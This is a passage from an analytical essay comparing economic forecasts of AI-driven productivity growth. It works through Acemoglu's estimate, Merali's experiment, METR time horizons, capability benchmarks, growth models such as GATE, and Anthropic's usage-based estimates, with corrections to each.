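where p is the chance that the result is usable, b is the time spent on instructions, c is the time spent checking and T is the time the work takes without AI. With half an hour of instructions, two hours of checking and an 80 percent chance of success, the agent saves 55 percent of the ten hours.

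The chance of success depends on the number of steps. If an agent makes an error that ruins the result in 1 percent of steps, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37 percent of the time. If the error rate is 0.1 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The table shows the saving when instructions and checking together take a quarter of the original time:

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
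|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 70% | 65% |

The more reliable agent is only slightly better on a task of ten steps, but it saves more than five times as much on a task of 100 steps. A forecaster who measured savings on short tasks would miss most of this improvement, which is one reason later forecasters turned to time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. The calculation understates the savings when agents notice and correct their own mistakes, or when a person can repair the work without starting again.

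Checking the agent's work may be the largest task left for people. If the analyst needed five hours to check the report instead of two, the time saved would fall from 55 to 25 percent. In an August interview reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu said that users of current AI must do "a lot of detailed babysitting". He saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Checking is also easiest in coding, because programmers can run automatic tests on much of what an agent writes, whereas a lawyer who receives a 40-page contract from an agent may have to read all of it.

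### A gain three times the size of Acemoglu's

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested whether newer models save more time. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders scored it at least 5 out of 7.

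Participants with AI earned 81.3 percent more base pay per minute. Since the base pay for each task was fixed, this measures how much faster they worked. This figure is about three times Acemoglu's 27 percent, and putting it into his formula with nothing else changed raises his total from 0.66 to 2.0 percent.

That substitution treats a gain in speed as a saving in cost. Someone who works 81.3 percent faster finishes an hour's work in 33 minutes, which saves 45 percent of the time. The difference is small for small gains, since producing 14 percent more per hour saves 12 percent of the time, but it is large here. With a 45 percent saving, Acemoglu's formula gives 1.1 percent. The higher figure of 2.0 percent is correct if the elasticity of substitution between the affected work and everything else is two, so that customers buy much more of the work as it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of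 one, the total is 1.5 percent.

The gain was much smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. The $0.34 gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Merali calls these tasks "agentic", but the participants had only a chatbot that took in and produced text. They had to operate the spreadsheet and send the email themselves, which an agent could have done for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much agents save. Its tasks were also short, taking 20 to 60 minutes, compared with projects that last days.

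Merali also found that people supervising AI improved the work of weak models but made the work of the strongest ones worse. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI scored an average of 3.5 out of 7, people using AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, and the best models working alone scored more than 6. A firm might therefore get better results by handing short, well-defined tasks entirely to AI. In ordinary work, however, a manager often knows things about a client that no written brief contains, and participants in the experiment had no such advantage.

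### How the estimate reaches 20 percent

Merali found that each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by another 8 percent. Extending this trend for five years, the midpoint of a decade, raises the productivity gain on each task from 81 to 175 percent:

1.813 / 0.92^5 − 1 = 1.75

Merali then multiplied this gain by the exposed share and the labour share:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9 percent

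The result is 30 times Acemoglu's. The larger gain per task accounts for a factor of about 6.5. Another factor of more than four comes from dropping his limit that only 23 percent of exposed tasks are profitable to automate, on the grounds that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. The low running cost is a good reason to raise that share, but it doesn't justify 100 percent, which assumes that firms adopt AI for every exposed task within ten years.

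The total also treats the 175 percent gain in speed as if it were a saving. A task done 2.75 times as fast takes 64 percent less time. The table corrects for this and then restores a discount for work on which AI is not worth using:

| Calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Merali's estimate | 19.9% |
| With a 64% time saving | 7.2% |
| With a 64% time saving on half of exposed work | 3.6% |
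| With a 64% time saving on 23% of exposed work | 1.7% |

As with the smaller gain, the published figure would be right if the elasticity of substitution were two. If the elasticity were one, all exposed work were affected and nothing else changed, the total would be 12 percent.

Using the midpoint makes Merali's estimate lower than the method implies, because the total gain after ten years depends on what AI can do in year ten. Extending the trend for the full decade would raise the published total to 36 percent. The time saving would rise only from 64 to 76 percent, since it cannot exceed 100 percent.

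The trend is uncertain because it covers at most three years of models. Merali also counted participants without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the measured 8 percent may come from having any AI rather than from having a newer model. For tasks that needed other software, the decline was 4.8 percent a year and could have been due to chance.

The 3.6 percent in the table is a more reasonable estimate than 20 percent. It equals about 0.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, five times what Acemoglu's figure implies. It could still be too low, because Merali lets AI become faster but keeps the exposed share at its 2023 value. If agents doubled that share, the total would double.

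### What Acemoglu changed in 2026

In April 2026 Acemoglu rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years, according to Hemmadi's *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (2026). In May he discussed agents and AI apps in an interview with MIT Technology Review, announced in *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026).

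By June, Acemoglu still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over ten years, close to the 0.53 percent he had calculated in 2024 after allowing for hard tasks. He also still expected firms to automate about 5 percent of tasks profitably (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said much larger gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.

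In July, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise his estimate. Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically". He said that models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but that the applications firms need in order to use them had developed slowly. He thought agents made the future more uncertain, and said it would be a "game-changer" if they helped produce ready-made software that small and medium-sized firms could buy within two or three years. He expected slower progress, and he gave no new figure.

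Cowen suggested that AI should add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as computers did in the late 1990s. Acemoglu wished it would, but pointed out that firms had spent about 20 years investing in computers before that boom. He expected only one or two years of very rapid growth between 2024 and 2034.

Acemoglu still expected little automation because, as he argues in an essay from the same month, AI is far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs (虎嗅网, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会*, 2026, a Chinese translation). By October he was writing that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", but that AI companies might be creating a distorted form of intelligence (Gans, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, 2026).

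Acemoglu has therefore given up part of the fixed-technology assumption while keeping nearly the same forecast. If AI saves 45 percent of the time on each task instead of 27 percent, the total stays at 0.66 percent only if firms use it for 14 percent of exposed work instead of 23 percent. Slow development of applications could keep use that low. But his forecast now requires slower adoption than he assumed in 2024, and faster models make that harder to defend because they increase what a firm loses by waiting.

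### Experts who expect capable AI and slow growth

Economists who expect AI to improve do not necessarily forecast fast growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, the median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Respondents also forecast how far AI would advance by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the average probabilities for the two faster scenarios. The rapid scenario includes robots that can work effectively in homes and factories anywhere in the world.

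| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 14% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 16% |
| Skilled forecasters | 55% | 13% |
| General public | 59% | 18% |

Economists and AI specialists in the survey gave almost the same answers, so they showed little of the disagreement over future capability that Cunningham's criticism suggests. His criticism applies to economists' published models, which can leave out progress that the economists themselves expect. The specialists may also be less optimistic than the heads of AI companies.

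*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports several reasons why the respondents expected modest growth. Past technologies took a long time to affect the economy. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and businesses need time to adopt new tools. Some economists thought that rapid progress could even reduce output, by causing war or social unrest or by leading many people to stop working.

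Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists expect less growth largely because of the bottlenecks described in growth theory. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040, and explosive growth might not become noticeable until after 2100.

The survey's design may also have lowered the forecasts. The questionnaire displayed historical data prominently, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. Even when they assumed rapid progress, the economists forecast growth far below the 30 percent a year that some models produce. They also answered before most of the advances of 2026.

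A forecast of 2.5 percent can also come from an economist who thinks much faster growth is possible. Suppose an economist sees an 86 percent chance of 2.2 percent growth and a 14 percent chance that rapid AI progress raises growth to 6 percent. The economist's median forecast is 2.2 percent, but the average is 2.7 percent. Most of the expected gain from AI then comes from an outcome the economist considers unlikely.

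## Measures of AI capability as inputs to growth models

Forecasters who drop the fixed-technology assumption need another way to predict what AI will be able to do in 2030 or 2035. Many extend a trend in some measure of AI performance and convert it to growth. They estimate what share of tasks AI could do at each future score, then use a production function to turn that share into output. Some also assume that part of the extra output pays for more computing power, which raises the score again. Estimating the share of tasks is the weakest step, because nobody has measured what share of the economy's tasks corresponds to a given score.

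### Computing power and time horizons

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) cites a 2022 estimate that the compute behind leading AI systems had doubled about every six months over the previous decade, while the performance of the best chips doubled about every two years. Compute is easy to count, but it is an input, so it does not show whether the resulting model is useful. It also leaves out improvements in algorithms. Modellers often correct for this by using "effective compute", which counts an algorithm that needs half the calculations to reach the same performance as a doubling of compute.

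The time horizon measures results instead. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50 percent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR timed software engineers on most of 228 tasks and relied on an expert's figure for the other 29 percent. It then had each AI attempt the tasks several times and fitted a curve:

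log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, a is higher for more capable AIs, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. GPT-4's was about four minutes.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any eight-hour job.

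By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the newest models failed. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

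The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reported that METR's estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when it enlarged its task set in January 2026. Over three years, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, and one of 131 days by about 330.

### The Epoch index and tests built from paid work

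The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. The index covers more subjects than METR's tasks do, but its points don't correspond to any quantity outside the index, so a rise from 166 to 174 shows that the best model has improved but not how many more hours of work it could do.

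Two other tests use work that people do for pay. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the best model's work was as good as the professional's or better on 74 percent of tasks.

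The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest automation rate rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in under eight months.

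| Measure | What it counts | Latest value | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations in the largest training runs | Doubling every six months (2022 estimate) | Whether the model is useful |
| METR time horizon | Length of task that AI completes half the time | About one work week (November 2026) | Most work outside software |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined score on many benchmarks | 174 (November 2026) | Any link to hours or pay |
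| GDPval | Tasks on which AI at least equals a professional | 74% (February 2026) | Gathering information and dealing with clients |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects on which AI at least equals a professional | 15.8% (July 2026) | Most office work, since the projects lean toward design and media |

In February, the best GDPval score was 74 percent and the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent. A forecaster who treated each score as the share of computer work that AI can do would get inputs that differ by a factor of 18. Neither score is suitable for this use. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval covers a narrow slice of the relevant jobs, and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index have to produce something that judges can see or hear.

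### Why a longer horizon does not give a share of wages

If AI has a time horizon of one hour that doubles every six months, it would reach 40 hours after 5.3 doublings (log₂ 40), or about 2.7 years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take 1.6 years.

To estimate growth from this, a forecaster must also know what share of the economy's pay goes to tasks that take between one and 40 hours. The table shows the results of Acemoglu's formula for two hypothetical economies when the only input changed is the share of pay going to tasks newly within AI's reach.

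| | Pay for tasks under 1 hour | Pay for tasks of 1 to 40 hours | Pay for longer tasks or work AI cannot do | TFP gain from the longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Economy B | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.3% |

The same progress in AI produces a gain about six times as large in the first economy. No official statistics break down pay by task length, and workers would disagree about where one task ends and the next begins.

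Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. AI could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly. A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI, which is true in software but was not true across the index's mix of freelance work.

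Even within software, the same proportional increase in the horizon requires a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

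### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh sort tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, rather than using time horizons. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises as computing power grows. The effect on growth depends on how many tasks lie just above that threshold and whether there is a most difficult task.

In their "business-as-usual" scenario, harder tasks always remain, and automation continues at the steady pace that Aghion and colleagues studied. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2 percent. In two scenarios that end in AGI, the computing needed for any human task has an upper limit, because the brain's capacity is finite. Machines can do every human task within 20 years in one of these scenarios and within five in the other, the two ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.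 In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones.

These scenarios are all compatible with the same trend in computing power. If compute quadruples every year, AI automates 1 percent of the remaining tasks with each quadrupling in the business-as-usual scenario, and all of them after five quadruplings in the five-year scenario. Korinek and Suh chose the distributions of tasks to illustrate different possibilities, not to fit data on what AI had automated so far.

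In the 20-year AGI scenario, growth eventually settles at 18 percent a year. The formula is

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

where A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital once machines can do every task, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to fast growth. Computing power does not appear in the formula. The trend in compute helps decide when the economy reaches full automation, but not how fast it grows afterwards.

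Growth of 18 percent a year also requires society to invest 56 percent of its output. Long-run growth in this model equals the investment rate times A, minus depreciation, so an economy that invested 30 percent would grow by 5 percent a year. One that invested 20 percent would not grow, because new machines would only replace those that wore out. An investment rate of 56 percent is a strong assumption, even though a high return on capital would encourage people to save more.

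In some of Korinek and Suh's extensions, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and growth eventually stops. In others, AI automates research as well as production, and growth can keep accelerating. Both results follow from assumptions about bottlenecks and idea production from earlier growth theory, so better measurements of AI would not settle which is closer to the truth.

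### Davidson's model and GATE

Korinek and Suh take the rise in computing power as given. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which followed the report on explosive growth, instead links AI investment, compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on that approach. In GATE, investment buys chips and funds research, which together increase effective compute. More compute lets AI do more tasks and provides more "digital workers" for each one. This raises output, part of which is reinvested.

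The equation that links compute to automation is

share automated = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

where s is the share of tasks that machines already do, C is effective compute, C₀ is the amount at which AI starts to automate more, and T is the amount at which it can do everything. The formula applies between C₀ and T. Davidson's model supplied the idea of the "FLOP gap", the distance between those two points in powers of ten (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the calculations that compute counts).

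For example, suppose AI can do 10 percent of tasks at C₀ = 10^30 calculations and all tasks at T = 10^34. At 10^32, halfway between the thresholds on a logarithmic scale, it can do 55 percent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the share rises from 10 to 100 percent in four years. Raising both thresholds a thousandfold delays the start and end of this rise by three years. Lowering C₀ to 10^26 while keeping T the same makes the rise start four years earlier and last eight years.

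An upper limit on the effect on output assumes that automated work is free and that everyone can move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is one half and the gap is four powers of ten, output quadruples in the first two years, or grows about 100 percent a year. If the gap is eight powers of ten, growth is about 33 percent a year. GATE's growth rates are lower than such limits because digital workers need chips, and the economy can build chips and factories only at a limited speed.

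*GATE*'s documentation calls the amount of compute needed for automation highly uncertain and lets users try a wide range of values. Some evidence supports the smooth rise that the equation assumes. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's performance on more than 6,000 work tasks, collecting over 60,000 ratings. They found that AI was improving steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. But they studied only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results do not show when AI will be able to do other tasks.

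GATE's default settings produce the 30 percent world growth by 2035 that Cunningham lists for Epoch AI. Ege Erdil said this was not his personal prediction, but his statement concerned average US growth over ten years. Growth could average much less than 30 percent over a decade and still reach that rate in the final year.

Several of GATE's simplifications probably make its projected growth too fast. The model does not distinguish physical from mental work, although AI has advanced more slowly at physical work. It leaves out shortages of training data, and it assumes that a single planner makes all investments to maximize social welfare. By default, it also assumes that displaced workers move immediately to tasks that AI cannot yet do. If they could not move at all, output in the four-power example would double in two years instead of quadrupling.

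GATE also omits AI's contribution to research outside computing, which could make growth faster. Epoch AI left it out partly because including it often leads to growth that accelerates without limit, which the model cannot handle. A similar model that included it could therefore produce growth above GATE's result of 30 percent.

### Success on half of attempts

Firms can rarely rely on a system that fails half the time, so the usual 50 percent horizon overstates the work they can hand over. If an AI with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of ten-hour tasks, METR's curve gives a rough estimate of 24 minutes for the tasks it could complete 99 percent of the time.

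METR replies that the time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. In the example, the 99 percent horizon is 6.6 doublings behind the 50 percent horizon. That is a delay of 3.3 years if the horizon doubles every six months, or two years at the latest pace. METR's expectation is reasonable but untested at 99 percent, because testing it would require many more short tasks.

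An average success rate of 50 percent can also include many tasks that a model completes reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks GPT-5 always completed could give it those with little risk.

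In November 2026, Google researchers tested how consistently AI models answer similar questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, the share of groups solved at least once was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share solved every time.

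This is good evidence that single-try scores overstate reliability, but the best models were more reliable than the drop suggests. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure was much higher, which means that mistakes cluster on particular questions, and 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception. A firm could keep people on work that depends on visual perception and use AI for the rest.

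Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one AI model had already failed, so the exam concentrates on AI's weak spots. Individual volunteers without calculators or other aids made mistakes too. They were right 90.8 percent of the time on the 136 original questions from which the variants came. Employers already manage human error with checks and second opinions, and can do the same with AI if checking is cheap enough.

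Failures cost money even when someone catches them. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5, the model that scored 15.8 percent, to spend up to $150 on each freelance project. If every attempt used the whole budget and the client could not tell in advance which would succeed, each acceptable project would cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking the work. The original clients paid freelancers about $600 on average. At a 50 percent success rate, the cost would fall to $300, so a moderate improvement in reliability could suddenly make AI worth using for a large amount of work.

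### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Most of these tests give the AI clear instructions and everything it needs. METR compares its human testers to new employees or outside contractors, who know little about the project. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks. A program can pass every automatic test and still be hard for colleagues to use or maintain, and AI's scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running such a test.

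METR's November update included work that requires judgment, such as designing new tests of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI companies can train models extensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress on those problems may overstate progress on others.

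Epoch AI ran a more realistic test using its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. The best models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) tested the next generation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee either. A model that scores 65 percent could still save a lot of time if an employee can finish the work quickly, but growth models such as GATE, which count a task as either automated or not, do not account for this partial help.

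People who extrapolate these trends can answer that AI's performance on messy work may only lag behind its performance on tidy work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. If the lag is constant, a forecast based on software tasks has the right growth curve, but its dates are too early. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, the forecast will become less accurate every year.

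The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence so far that AI is also improving quickly at real paid work, but part of its rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent comes from better testing. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise the work. Firms would benefit from those changes too, but the gain is partly one-time, so assuming the same pace of improvement would probably overstate how much freelance work AI can do in 2027.

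## Growth estimates that AI developers make from their own usage data

Companies that sell AI have records of how people use their products, which other forecasters lack. A usage-based estimate is a growth estimate built from these records. It starts from work that people have chosen to give to AI, whereas an exposure score starts from work that AI might be able to do. The companies that make usage-based estimates are a new source of growth forecasts, and they have a stake in the results.

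Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, calculated that the AI available at the time could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for ten years, doubling the average rate since 2019.

### From a conversation to a growth rate

Tamkin and McCrory took 100,000 conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from both free and paid accounts. The calculation then went as follows:

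1. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the same work without AI.
2. Claude also estimated how long the user had spent, including time to type, read and review the answers.
3. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in the O*NET database and took the median times for each task.
4. Claude estimated how each occupation divides its working time among its tasks. Programmers, for example, spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code.
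5. Tamkin and McCrory weighted the gain on each task by working time and pay, and added up the results. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as no gain.

The average conversation covered work that would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI. Claude estimated that using it cut the time needed by about 80 percent.

Each task adds this much to labour productivity:

contribution = occupation's share of US pay × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

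In one of the study's examples, Claude estimated that users spent 11 minutes on curriculum work that would otherwise take 4.5 hours. The ratio is 24.5, and its natural logarithm is 3.2. If the teachers who do this work earn 1 percent of all US pay and spend 5 percent of their time on it, the contribution to growth is 0.01 × 0.05 × 3.2, or 0.16 percent. Over ten years, that is 0.016 percentage points a year.

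Together, the tasks raise labour productivity by about 18 percent over the decade, assuming that firms invest more as AI makes them more productive. Software developers account for 19 percent of that gain and general managers for about 6 percent, while restaurants, construction and retail add little. The equivalent gain in TFP is 1.1 percentage points a year. McCrory told TIME that in such models, labour productivity growth would equal GDP growth if the supply of labour stayed the same.

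The 1.8 points are an estimate of the potential gain, calculated by assuming that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI does not improve in that time. Anthropic wrote that the figure was not a prediction. It suggested that the figure could be an approximate lower bound as models improve, though uneven adoption might reduce the gains in the short term.

### Allowing for failures and bottlenecks

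In January 2026, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues revised the estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, using a million chat conversations and a million requests sent through Anthropic's API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025, and both again gave 1.8 points.

By its own assessment, Claude succeeded in 67 percent of the chats and 49 percent of the API requests. Multiplying the gain on each task by its success rate, to account for failures, lowered the growth estimate to 1.2 percentage points for chats and 1.0 for the API.

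They also allowed for bottlenecks within each job. The first study had in effect assumed an elasticity of substitution of one. In the teacher example, curriculum work takes two hours of a 40-hour week, and AI cuts it to about five minutes. That saves less than 5 percent of the week, but the teacher's estimated productivity rises by 17 percent because the formula assumes that the teacher could usefully produce over 24 times as much curriculum material. With an elasticity of one half, the gain is 5 percent, the same as if the teacher spent the saved time on the usual mix of work.

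The table shows each assumption applied to the teacher, using the average chat success rate of 67 percent, and the published results for the United States.

| Assumption | Teacher's productivity gain | US gain from chats, pp a year | US gain from the API, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failures | 11% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity of one half) | 5.0% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
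| Failures and bottlenecks | 4.6% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy substitution (elasticity of 1.5) | 31% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) gives an adjusted range of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, which covers the results of adjusting for either failures or bottlenecks alone. Adjusting for both gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8. Failures lower the estimate less once bottlenecks are included, because the work AI speeds up is then such a small part of the job.

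The adjustment for failures is probably too small. The average chat covered work that would take a person 3.1 hours and took the user 15.4 minutes, a saving of 92 percent. Multiplying the logarithm of the speedup by the 67 percent success rate still leaves a saving of 81 percent. If users had to redo all the failed work by hand, they would spend an average of 77 minutes and save 59 percent. With bottlenecks also included, the US figure for chats would then be about 0.6 instead of 0.8. Appel and colleagues defend their method by arguing that people may use AI only for the parts of a task where it works. That is plausible for drafting a report with Claude, but less so for writing a program, which has to work as a whole.

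The second estimate of 1.8 points a year also supports the first less than it appears to. With a larger sample, Appel and colleagues had to decide how many times a task must appear before it counts, and they chose 200 times in a million because that reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. The higher figure is less believable, since it assumes that all workers will soon use AI for tasks that almost nobody yet brings to Claude. But the method cannot give a precise estimate, because its result nearly triples with the choice of cutoff.

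### Why the result is so far above Acemoglu's

Anthropic and Acemoglu both rely on Hulten's theorem and the same list of tasks. Dividing Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66 percent by his labour share, which is how Anthropic converts TFP to labour productivity, gives a labour productivity gain of 1.2 percent over ten years. Anthropic's unadjusted total is about 15 times as large.

Adhikari's explanation, larger time savings on the same 18 to 20 percent of wages, doesn't fit Anthropic's figures. Saving 80 percent of the time on 19 percent of paid work would add about 3 points a year under its formula. A total of 1.8 implies that the matched tasks account for only about 11 percent of pay. The gap then has three sources of similar size:

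| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 4.6% | About 11% | 2.4 |
| Time or cost saved on that work | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Gain counted for each unit saved | 1 | 2 (from the logarithm) | 2.0 |
| Labour productivity gain over ten years | 1.2% | 18% | About 15 |

The bottleneck adjustment removes most of the doubling in the third row, since it counts little more than the hours saved.

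Acemoglu's 4.6 percent includes only the exposed work that he considered worth automating. Anthropic's calculation makes no such reduction because, according to Adhikari, people who already use Claude for a task have decided that doing so is worthwhile.

This is a good argument about the conversations in the sample, at least for paying users. People with free accounts haven't shown that the work is worth what it costs to run the model. The argument is much weaker for workers outside the sample, because Anthropic applies the savings to everyone who does a matched task, including those who have tried AI and gone back to their old methods. The estimate therefore assumes universal adoption, which again raises the question of whether AI is worth using. If it were worth using for only half of the work within each matched task, the estimate would fall from 1.8 points to 0.9.

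Anthropic's later study of robots, *What work can robots do?* (2026), did account for costs. It found that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Chatbots cost far less than robots, so it would be wrong to discount estimates for chatbots this heavily. Still, the study shows that machines may be able to do far more tasks than they can do at a competitive cost.

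### Whether people save as much time as Claude estimates

Claude estimated how long the work would take a person, and nobody timed the users. In one of two checks on Claude's judgment, Anthropic reworded the question, and the answers barely changed. This shows that Claude is consistent, but it could be making the same mistake every time.

The second check used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude estimated the times from only each task's title and description. It ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts, with a correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50. Correlations on the logarithm of the times, which also reflect how much the tasks differ in length, were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude also tended to overestimate the times. If its estimates of unaided time are twice the true figure, a true saving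 of 60 percent looks like 80 percent, and the 1.8-point estimate should be about 1.0.

This check covered only software, and it did not test the other half of the calculation, the time people spend when they use AI. Claude was instructed to allow for time spent reviewing answers and, where relevant, working outside the conversation. But it can't see work done after the last message, such as an afternoon spent correcting a contract that took ten minutes to draft. For an average task that would take 84 minutes without AI, Claude's estimates imply about 17 minutes with it. Another 20 minutes of unseen checking would reduce the saving from 80 to 56 percent and the growth estimate from 1.8 points to about 0.9.

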